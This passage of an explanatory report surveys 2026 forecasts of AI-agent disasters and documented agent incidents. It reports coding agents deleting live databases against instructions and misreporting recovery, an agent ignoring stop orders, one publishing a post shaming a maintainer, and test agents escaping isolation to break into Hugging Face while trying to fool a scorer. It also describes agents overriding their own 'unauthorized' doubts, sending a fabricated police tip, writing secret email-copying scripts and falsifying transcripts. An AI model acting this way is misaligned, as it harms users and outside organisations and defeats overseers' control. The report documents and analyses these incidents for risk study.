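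Forrester, a technology advisory firm, was more definite. In October 2025 its *Predictions 2026* said that an agentic AI deployment "will cause a public breach and lead to employee dismissals". The firm reasoned that agents without proper safeguards may sacrifice accuracy for speed, especially when they deal directly with customers. It added that such breaches result from a cascade of failures, so dismissing one employee would be scapegoating. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Forrester* (2025), the prediction covers both deliberate and accidental data exposure by agents.

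Forrester set no minimum size for the breach and gave no probability. A leak of a few hundred customer records would satisfy the first half of the prediction. The second half, about dismissals, is harder to check because a company can dismiss people quietly or give another reason. The word "will" shouldn't be read as a probability of 100%, because Forrester used it for all its headline predictions, including that spending on quantum security would exceed 5% of IT security budgets and that five governments would nationalise or restrict telecom infrastructure.

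The most detailed story of trouble in 2026 was the Rogue Replication Timeline, an alternative version of *AI 2027* that Alvin Ånestrand published in May 2025. In it, the first AI that can copy itself across cloud servers without human control appears in early 2026, about a year before *AI 2027* has a model that might be able to do so. Around six months later, somebody releases a similarly capable model for anyone to download. Some people run it carelessly and others send copies out on purpose, and by November 2026 about 100,000 rogue AIs are operating.

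Even this story doesn't contain a clear billion-dollar event in 2026. In Ånestrand's scenario, 70% of the rogue AIs try to earn money, mostly for the people who launched them, and 20% engage in cyberwarfare. About 3% have destructive goals. They attack power grids, ports and water-treatment plants, but most of the attacks fail because the AIs are only about as good at hacking as human professionals. They can't yet crash the financial markets. The worst disaster, an engineered pandemic, comes in August 2027. Much of the harm in 2026 also comes from AIs that people deliberately sent out to cause it, so it wouldn't be a mishap. Like the work it is modelled on, the story is a scenario forecast.

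Some readers of the original *AI 2027* also expected more rogue agents, but not by 2026. One AI safety researcher, writing in April 2025, agreed fully with the chapters on mid-2025 and late 2026. He disputed several details of the chapters on late 2025 and on early and mid-2026, such as a single company leading the field and China's response, but none of those objections concerned damage by agents. He expected a more chaotic 2027 than the scenario described. He thought that by August 2027 clumsy agents would be loose on the internet, earning money by flattering people and begging, that more capable agents would be trying to escape from their datacentres, and that hardly anyone outside the field would care.

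### Later forecasts, from 2026

People who made forecasts in 2026 had seen a year of agents in ordinary use, so their forecasts don't show what anyone expected before that use began. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about coding agents, made the most confident forecast. In January he predicted a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year (Willison, 2026, *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*).

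The name refers to the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, after engineers and managers had grown used to a risk that had not yet hurt anyone. Willison thought that programmers, himself included, were making the same mistake by giving coding agents almost unlimited control of their computers and feeling safer each time nothing went wrong. The worst case he described was a worm that spreads by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an agent will read and obey. The worm would infect a programmer's computer, then reach other people's machines by adding itself to any software packages the programmer could publish.

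This argument is a reason not to treat a harmless 2025 as proof that agents were safe. But it would also be consistent with any number of harmless years, and Willison admitted that he had been predicting such a headline-grabbing attack every six months and it had not happened. He gave neither a probability nor a cost. An attack by a hostile programmer would also be deliberate rather than a mishap, even though agents would carry it out.

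Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* set its threshold at $100 million of damage in 2026. Its price was 22% on 19 April 2026, with 23 traders, and 25% on 9 May, with 26. An AI that operates in ways its developers didn't intend counts, even if it doesn't try to escape, but misuse by people doesn't. Under the written rules, an agent that deleted the wrong database might be enough, although one trader found it hard to imagine a $100 million loss of control by an AI that couldn't also install itself permanently on somebody's unsecured servers. The rules also count economic harm from market disruptions, which the billion-dollar market mostly excludes.

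The closest match to a mishap by a deployed agent was the Manifold question *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?*. The company must be worth more than $10 billion, and its own staff must have started the agent without intending harm. The agent must cause more than $1 billion of damage, bankrupt the company or cut its market value by at least half. Damage from faulty code written by an agent counts if the agent deployed the code itself, but not if a person approved it.

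On 19 April 2026 the price was 21%, from six traders. The loss-of-control market stood at 22% the same day, though its damage threshold was a tenth as high and it was not restricted to large companies. Almost any event that met the stricter rules would also meet the looser ones, so the two prices left only about one percentage point for losses of control that cost between $100 million and $1 billion or happened outside large companies. Smaller losses should be more common than larger ones, so at least one price was probably wrong. Both markets also depend on evidence that becomes public by about the end of 2026, and a company that discovers a loss in December may not disclose it until spring.

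### How confident the forecasters were

| Site | Event | Deadline | Probability | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | AI causes a single event costing $1 billion or 100 lives | End of 2026 | 34% in July 2025; 25% in October 2025 | 70; 71 |
| Metaculus | AI malfunction costs $1 billion or 100 lives | End of 2031 | 75%, later 80% | 135; 141 |
| Metaculus | AI cyberattack causes a billion-dollar infrastructure disaster | End of 2024 | 1% or less | 84 |
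| Manifold | AI causes $1 billion of damage or 1,000 deaths within three days | By 2027 | 15% | 3 |
| Manifold | Misaligned agent causes death, serious injury or $100,000 of damage | End of 2025 | 38% in April 2025 | 20 |
| Metaculus | Large cyberattack in which generative AI has an important causal role | End of 2025 | 19% | 3 |
| Manifold | Loss of control costs more than $100 million (later forecast) | End of 2026 | 22% in April 2026; 25% in May 2026 | 23; 26 |
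| Manifold | Large company badly damaged by its own agent (later forecast) | End of 2026 | 21% in April 2026 | 6 |

No named person appears to have published better than even odds, in 2024 or 2025, of an agent catastrophe by the end of 2026. Somebody may have done so in an obscure podcast or social-media post, but none of the better-known forecasters did. The early-catastrophe camp therefore consists of people who thought a catastrophe unlikely but gave it a substantial chance. The highest probability given for the end of 2026 was 34%.

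Some anonymous traders may have been more confident than that, since a person who bought shares at 34% presumably thought the true chance was higher, perhaps above 50%. The gap between the median and the mean on Metaculus shows a similar spread of opinion. But readers can't tell from either site's headline figure who held the extreme views or why.

The named forecasters were most confident when they predicted little harm or didn't say how much. Toews was sure there would be an incident but expected it to hurt nobody, and Forrester was sure there would be a breach but didn't say how large. Marcus described a future cyberattack that would be the worst in history, but called it a small possibility.

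## What deployed agents damaged in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026 deployed agents deleted databases, files and emails, interrupted online services and ran up bills. The victims often recovered part of what they had lost, and few published a cost. The largest loss with a reported dollar figure is $47,000.

### Two cases from 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Although he had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, it ran a command that erased the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then reported that he couldn't restore the data. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it restored the records.

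Lemkin reported the episode on X. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that Replit would keep test databases separate from live ones. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) cites the episode as one that surfaced first on X and forced Replit to update its agent. The lasting loss was small, but only because Lemkin didn't believe what the agent told him.

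In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, were using its coding agent Kiro to fix a fault. According to the press report that Halamish and Tokarev (2026) summarise in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate" part of a live system, and a service that customers use to analyse their cloud costs went down for about 13 hours. Amazon disputes the cause. The same report linked a second outage to Amazon's AI tools.

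Amazon called the December outage a user error. An engineer's account had wider permissions than it should have had, and Amazon said that any other tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same interruption. It also said that the outage affected one service in one region and that no customer enquired about it. It denied that the second outage had happened. Both accounts of the December outage could be true, since the engineer's permissions could have allowed Kiro to delete the system. If nobody told Kiro to do so, the outage was an agent's mishap, even though a person had set the permissions wrongly.

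The Financial Times broke the story in February 2026, so the disclosure delay was about two months.

### February and March 2026

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, lost emails in February 2026 when her own AI agent deleted them in bulk. She had asked OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own computers, to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. According to *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026), the agent ignored her repeated orders to stop, and she had to force it to shut down. Krueger, who campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, doesn't say how many messages Yue lost or recovered.

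Yue said her inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation, and that her instruction to wait was lost as a result. The agent had worked well on a small practice inbox beforehand. If she was right, the successful trial was little evidence of how the agent would handle a larger task.

The same month, an agent damaged the reputation of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Shambaugh had rejected a change the agent submitted to the library, and the agent then wrote and published a blog post shaming him. The agent's owner later released its instructions, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues found nothing in them designed to trigger such behaviour. Shambaugh documented the case himself.

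Amazon's troubles in March were far larger, but it is doubtful that they count as agent damage. On 5 March its shopping site and app failed for several hours, and many customers couldn't see prices or check out. Amazon blamed a software deployment. Days later the Financial Times reported that an internal briefing note on a run of outages had listed changes made with generative AI among the contributing factors.

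Amazon replied that only one of the incidents under review had involved AI tools, and that none had involved AI-written code. In that one incident, it said, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal page. By Amazon's account, a person made the harmful change and no agent acted. Outsiders can't check this without Amazon's internal records. Whether an agent was responsible matters because Amazon's several hours without sales probably cost more than any of the other cases.

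### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and backups with a single command, Live Science reported in *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when a login credential didn't match. It tried to solve the problem by itself and, in an unrelated file, found a token, a kind of password for programs, that gave access to the company's cloud provider, Railway. PocketOS had meant the token for a limited purpose, but it carried broad permissions, according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*. The agent used it to delete a storage volume, apparently assuming that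 the volume belonged only to the test copy. The volume also held the live data and the backups. Railway didn't ask for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Rental firms lost reservations and new sign-ups, and some couldn't find the records of customers who had arrived to collect a car. The Indian Express, in *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, reported that PocketOS had restored a partial backup with significant gaps. Staff had to reconstruct bookings by hand. Halamish and Tokarev write that recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old copy stored elsewhere, and that some recent data was permanently lost. None of these accounts gives a financial estimate of the damage.

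Nearly everything known about the case comes from the founder, Jer Crane, who posted about it on X and said he had contacted lawyers. The retellings differ on whether the deletion resulted from a misunderstood order. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent misread an instruction to "clean up unused resources", but also reproduces a written explanation in which the agent said Crane "never asked me to delete anything".

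That explanation also lists the safety rules the agent had broken, and many headlines called it a confession. It is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, more usefully distinguishes between an agent's instructions and its access. The agent broke its written rules but used only access that PocketOS had left within its reach. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, goes further and objects to describing such tools as if they were people. He said in September 2026 that when AI companies had claimed a system slipped out of control, the logs later showed it doing what it had been told. If Crane's account is right, the PocketOS case fits that argument poorly, because the rules in force forbade what the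 agent did.

The Replit, Kiro and PocketOS incidents had the same cause. In each, an agent doing routine technical work had access to live data or a live system, and no technical barrier stopped a destructive command. The outcomes differed largely because of the backups. Lemkin had a working rollback, whereas PocketOS had stored its most recent backups in the place the agent erased.

### Reports since the summer of 2026

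Later cases are more numerous but less well documented. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, destroyed his work. In Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season and months of editing. That could be the most expensive deletion so far, but if the studio still has the footage, it can edit the season again.

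Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* relays two cases at unnamed American companies that Leeron Walter described to Bloomberg. Walter is a vice president at Teramind, which sells software for monitoring employees. At a large retailer, an employee used AI to automate customer emails, and a mistake in the instructions caused false refund and cancellation messages to go to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. At an electronics company, a flagship device was listed at 85% off for three hours because of a faulty prompt, and more than 700 customers ordered it.

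The error in the second case was small but could have been expensive. If the device normally sold for $1,000 and the company honoured 700 orders, it gave away about $595,000 (700 × $850). But Walter did not name the price or the company, and the company may have cancelled the orders. Both faults began with what an employee wrote, so the two cases are also borderline as mishaps.

Most of the newer reports concern much smaller harms. Eastern Eye reported in *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) that an Australian gym member's OpenClaw agent removed another member from the waiting list for a popular morning class to give its user the place. The agent later apologised but couldn't restore the other member's position.

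### Who counts incidents, and how

The closest thing to a list of damage by deployed agents is a count by two employees of Cyera, a data-security company. Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public records dated from September 2023 to May 2026. The records came from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, AI safety research, the security press and online discussions of failures. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to companies, including 188 in which an AI system harmed an organisation without any outside attacker.

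The largest group in their breakdown is the deletion of files, databases or code, with 65 cases. Another 30 cases involved interrupted services or physical disruption, 23 involved hidden errors such as invented records, and 19 involved financial harm. They also list 59 cases of weak access controls or bypassed safeguards and 22 of exposed data. These add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Some cases may be counted under two headings, or the breakdown may include cases that involved an attacker, but the article doesn't explain the difference.

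Individual cases vary widely. In a complaint on the software site GitHub, a Windows user reported that Claude Code had deleted large parts of his main drive while he left it unattended for about 40 minutes. According to another GitHub complaint, Claude Code moved about 1,446 USDT, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, from one of a user's accounts to another when he had asked it only to close a trade. He hadn't approved the transfer, but the money was still his.

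Some of Cyera's examples aren't agent mishaps. One is the exposure of 3.7 million customer records from an AI customer-service system at Sears, which the article attributes to badly configured storage or access controls. The disruption category includes stalled robotaxis, which aren't language-model agents. The figure of 188 is therefore too high for published mishaps by agents in the sense used here, though it is surely too low for all mishaps, published or not. Halamish and Tokarev believe they see only a fraction of the problem, because companies can fix a leaked password or a bad permission without telling anyone.

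Cyera also benefits from a broad definition and a rising total, because it sells a product for this kind of risk. In July 2026, two months after publishing the count, it was promoting that product, Agent Guardian, in *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026). The cases may still be true, and readers can look up many of them.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, set up its Loss of Control Observatory with support from the UK's AI Security Institute. The observatory searches X for posts that share a transcript or screenshot of an AI misbehaving. It looks for scheming, meaning that an AI secretly pursues goals its users or developers don't want, and for related behaviour such as ignoring an instruction. An incident doesn't have to involve damage, and a chatbot that lies to its user can count as one without operating any computer system.

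Between October 2025 and March 2026, Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected 3,391,950 posts that combined words about AI with words suggesting scheming or alarm. A cheap language model discarded 94.6% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 on the evidence for scheming, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. Posts that scored at least 5 made up 895 reports, and merging reports of the same event left 698 incidents.

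To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. Their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, and the model's agreement with their joint verdict was 0.77. So the model applied the rubric about as consistently as a person would. This doesn't show that the posts were genuine, and the paper accepts that some may be fake or exaggerated. It compares the system to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report side effects of medicines. Individual reports to that scheme can also be unreliable, but a sudden rise is worth investigating.

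About three-quarters of the incidents, 516 of 698, got the minimum score of 5, which allows for partial evidence or behaviour of minor scope. Only one reached 8, and none reached 9. The incident that scored 8 was an agent's attack on the matplotlib maintainer, which destroyed no data and had no reported financial cost. The score measures evidence of scheming, so a high score doesn't mean a large loss.

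Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold and complaints about AI in general 1.3-fold, so growing discussion of AI doesn't explain most of the increase. But neither comparison measures how many tasks people were giving to agents. If use grew fivefold over those months, the rate of misbehaviour per task may not have changed. Cyera's count has the same limitation. It found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which Cyera attributes to companies adopting coding agents.

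The Observatory's count had risen further by summer, to 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, against an earlier peak of 10.5 in March, according to the Hindustan Times. *ИИ-модели все чаще выходят из-под контроля пользователей*, The Insider's Russian report on the findings, gives a matching total of 338 incidents between 9 July and 7 August. Most of these incidents did no significant harm. The period includes the attack on Hugging Face, which may have made people more willing to post about misbehaving AI.

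According to Eastern Eye, most of the year's roughly 1,600 incidents came from software developers who use AI at work. A mishap in an accounts department is less likely to appear, because somebody has to notice it, recognise it as misbehaviour and post about it on X. The Centre doesn't sell security products, though its paper recommends more investment in this kind of monitoring.

Surveys reach companies that never post about their incidents. In September 2026 Cawley reported in *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* that these incidents had affected the firms' business or their customers. TechRadar published the article and tagged it with the name of Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI, so Dataiku probably supplied the survey. "Over half" is a share of firms, so a firm whose agent sent one wrong email could count the same as one that lost a database.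 "Gone rogue" could also cover an ordinary software error.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and Token Security, which sells security products, published a survey in April 2026. According to Claw Times, 65% of the organisations surveyed had at least one cybersecurity incident caused by AI agents in the previous twelve months. The most common consequence was data exposure, reported by 61%, while 35% reported financial losses. If that 35% is a share of the organisations with an incident, about 23% of all those surveyed lost money (0.65 × 0.35). Cyera found 19 public cases of financial harm in almost three years, so either firms with losses were overrepresented in the survey or most losses stay private.

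| Who counts | Source material | What counts as one | Result | Sells security products? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyera (Halamish and Tokarev) | Incident databases, research, press, online discussions | A case of harm to an organisation by an AI system, with no outside attacker | 188 from September 2023 to May 2026 | Yes |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Shaffer Shane and colleagues) | Posts on X with a transcript or screenshot | A distinct event scoring at least 5 out of 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour | 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026 | No |
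| UK survey (Cawley) | Firms' own answers | A firm that says an agent went rogue and affected its business or customers | Over half | Dataiku, the likely source, sells AI software |
| Cloud Security Alliance (Claw Times) | Organisations' own answers | An organisation with at least one agent-caused security incident in a year | 65% | Its partner, Token Security, does |

### The largest loss, and deaths

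The $47,000 figure comes from Halamish and Tokarev, who list three separate bills of that size from agents stuck in loops. One agent was running a research task, one was a system of several agents, and one made 2.3 million paid requests to a data service over a weekend. The identical amounts are suspicious, and the three bills may be versions of one story that spread online. Either way, a $47,000 bill is about 21,000 times smaller than the billion dollars in the best-known forecasts.

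Other figures in the same article are harder to count as losses. Some OpenClaw agents on $200-a-month subscriptions used between $1,000 and $5,000 of computing a day, which at the top rate would pass $47,000 in ten days. That is a running cost, and the article doesn't say who paid it. A trading agent lost 62% of its money in 17 days, but the loss can't be converted to dollars without the starting amount.

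The largest actual loss is almost certainly higher than $47,000. Two days of disruption for PocketOS and its customers, or a ruined television season, could easily cost more, and a company has little reason to publish the total. A loss of a few million dollars could go unreported indefinitely, but a billion-dollar loss would be hard to hide at a listed company, which has to explain large losses to its shareholders. An accident in October or November 2026 may also not be public yet.

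None of these case reports or counts includes a death attributed to a deployed agent's actions. Families in the United States have sued chatbot companies over suicides, but those lawsuits concern what a chatbot said. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic scheming among their 698 incidents.

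## When agents broke into outside systems

Deployed agents mostly damaged things that belonged to the people using them, but in 2026 agents being tested by several AI companies broke into the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests. The largest known case is the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 of OpenAI's agents. OpenAI has called it a "warning shot". Nobody has published what the attack cost.

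### What the agents were after

The attack began during a routine test of how well models can find and use weaknesses in software. On 8 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure this ability. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and didn't plan to release.

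Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with each other during the incident. METR found that some tasks were impossible because the flaw the agent was supposed to exploit wasn't exploitable.

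On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task set up a message board and asked for help. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to post more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had also read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that the automatic scorer would reject any answer not found by the intended method. Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to deceive the scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

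OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted their answers on the first night and passed. By OpenAI's account, they did everything that followed "for no improvement on evaluation score".

Accounts of the agents' motive differ. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and in August OpenAI still gave looking up solutions as a main cause. METR concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Either way, they were trying to pass a test and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, so the attack was a mishap even though the agents took each step deliberately. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

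Some agents identified the problem. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but the group went ahead. Another paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, until a third posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline.

The figures of 1,200 and 700 are good estimates rather than exact counts, because METR's evidence has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at 7 to 13 July. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without a note. About 7% of the transcripts also contained small passages that the agents themselves had falsified.

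### What they reached

The agents entered Hugging Face's working systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. In a personal blog post summarising Hugging Face's timeline, Dubach dates the first recovered action outside OpenAI to 9 July and sums the daily totals to 17,613 actions.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one. They obtained passwords and keys for the company's cloud accounts, code repositories and staff messaging platform. They downloaded four private code repositories and altered another, but the change never reached the company's live software.

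Some private data also left the company. Agents copied parts of private datasets into public ones. One agent downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a Hugging Face user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, another hacking test, so it would probably interest AI researchers more than criminals.

The agents also used systems belonging to other organisations. They took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud-computing company, and launched parts of the attack from it. Modal said its own platform was unharmed. At a company that OpenAI doesn't name, the agents used a customer's account to store stolen credentials and other material. OpenAI found no evidence of further harm there.

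The agents also harmed OpenAI's own systems. Their traffic had already knocked out an internal software service on 4 July, and by 19 July agents had full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI staff deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, shut 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages, and began rebuilding the cluster. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or the availability of its products.

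### How long OpenAI took to notice

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026), without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe. An alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, its staff connected the two incidents on 20 July, and the company told the public on 21 July.

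OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, 54 days before that alarm. They regained access on 8 July, 11 days before it.

However, OpenAI's staff had seen several signs in the meantime. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, as well as forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. After the outage of 4 July, investigators found that agents had taken over the service. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July.

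Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage didn't understand why the message board mattered. More alarms alone might not have prevented the attack, since the 27 June alarm worked but the people who answered it misjudged what they had found.

### What the attack harmed

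Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models, datasets or applications, and it verified that its published software was clean. The agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. On 16 July the company was still checking whether they had also reached customer or partner data. It reported the attack to the police, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines.

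The company's disclosure gives no cost. The closest evidence is in a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November. It alleges that the repairs occupied Hugging Face's security team for two weeks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). If the team had fifty people costing $5,000 a week each, that would be $500,000 of labour. Outside investigators, new equipment and lost business would add to it, but the total would have to be 2,000 times the labour cost to reach $1 billion.

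Hugging Face was also better prepared than most victims would be. A car rental firm with no security team might not have noticed the attack. Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring helped detect the intrusion, and AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. But safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker, so the company had to use GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines.

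### Intrusions by other test agents

After the news about Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six runs, across three incidents, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. That is about one run in 23,500, but this rate understates the risk in tests where escape was possible, because agents in properly isolated tests couldn't have reached outside systems.

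A setup mistake had left the tests connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 computers belonging to uninvolved people. In its reasoning, the model had called such an act on the real internet "not okay", then concluded that its surroundings were staged.

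Google had a similar problem in May. A test used a made-up company as its target, but the company's web address belonged to a real one, and the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. AI Central's *The Tireless Threat* reports that Gemini got into the systems of three real companies. In the Google and Anthropic cases, people had told the agents to break into systems, and the agents broke into the wrong ones. These cases are weaker examples of agents acting against instructions than the Hugging Face attack, where agents noted that the target was out of bounds.

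In June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It reached non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Investigators don't believe it saw anyone's medical information, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026). Transluce, an independent laboratory that studies AI behaviour, also found that OpenAI's agents had tried to extract data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a university library in New Mexico and the website Data USA. The Medicare case arose from a research task like those customers give agents every day, so it is better evidence about the risk from deployed agents than a hacking test is.

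The UK AI Security Institute allowed internet access in its own cyber tests and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. IST puts the total at 17, with 15 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the volunteer in charge. The volunteer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of harm.

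On 18 July an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to police in Philadelphia. It went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), an opinion article by an executive of the security firm Mitiga. A false tip can send armed officers to somebody's door, so this is one of the few cases where an agent's message could easily have led to physical harm.

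OpenAI began publishing incidents under a new disclosure framework in September. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first six. A month later OpenAI disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical and had taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In another case, its agents had posted 53 user-uploaded images to public hosting sites. OpenAI can't warn those users because it can no longer match the images to their accounts.

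OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.

| When it happened | When it became public | Developer | What the agents did | Known harm | Source |
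|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April 2026 | 30 July | Anthropic | Entered the live systems of three organisations | Malicious package ran on 15 outside computers; no cost published | IST |
| May | 18 September | Google | Entered three companies' systems | No figure | AI Central |
| June | September | OpenAI | Entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Non-public files reached; probably no personal medical data | Help Net Security |
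| 9–13 July | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | OpenAI | Attacked Hugging Face | Credentials, private code and some private data taken; no cost published | OpenAI |
| 18 July | After 72 days undetected | Anthropic | Sent a false tip to Philadelphia police | No figure | TechRadar |
| By early August | 4 August | Anthropic and OpenAI models, in UK government tests | Took 17 or 19 unsanctioned actions | No evidence of harm | IST |
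| Before mid-September | September | OpenAI | Posted 53 users' images publicly | Users' images exposed; users can't be identified | AI Central |
| Months before disclosure | By 16 October | OpenAI | Four incidents with financial, medical and government data | Two rated critical; no cost figure | Forlini |
| Not specified | July to October | Meta | Took unauthorised action in training or testing | No figure | TechRadar |
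| Autumn | 18 November | OpenAI | Wrote scripts to copy email secretly | None; the scripts never ran | Hindustan Times |

The problem extends beyond American developers. In October the AI company Cohere said that Qwen3.8, a model from China's Alibaba, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. The Vanguard USA reported this in *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

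### How many incidents there were

Totals vary by source. METR counts 44 incidents, and The Decoder reports that METR's Frontier Risk Report documents dozens across all the major AI companies. A TechRadar contributor counts roughly 30 accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between July and October. About half involved an outside party. His total, including other documented cases, is over 80.

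California alleges that OpenAI alone lost control of its agents at least 80 times and made only 27 of those cases public. The attorney general's office says OpenAI has admitted to the 80. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the allegation that the Hugging Face case was one of them. Inc. Russia, a news site for entrepreneurs, reports that, according to the attorney general, OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations of intrusions, some of which exposed employees' personal data. The complaint also mentions the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia.

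No court has tested these claims. OpenAI replied that it had investigated thoroughly, published its findings and told the affected organisations, and that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem. "Loss of control" could cover anything from an attack by hundreds of agents to a single agent opening a forbidden web page, so the 80 incidents can't be counted as 80 attacks on the scale of the Hugging Face one.

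### Attacks that people directed

People have also used agents to break into systems on purpose. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to spy on about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions. The agent was still clumsy, and sometimes overstated what it had found or claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

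The agent was doing what its users wanted, so this wasn't a mishap. Such an attack could still count toward Manifold's billion-dollar market if it did enough damage, but not toward Metaculus' malfunction question. Anyone adding up agent damage for both forecasts therefore needs a separate total for each.

Later disclosures can also move an incident from one total to the other. In its first announcement, Hugging Face compared the intrusion to the "agentic attacker" the security industry had been predicting, and wondered whether somebody had removed the safeguards from a commercial model. A careful reader on 17 July would probably have counted it as a deliberate attack, but four days later OpenAI revealed that nobody had ordered it.

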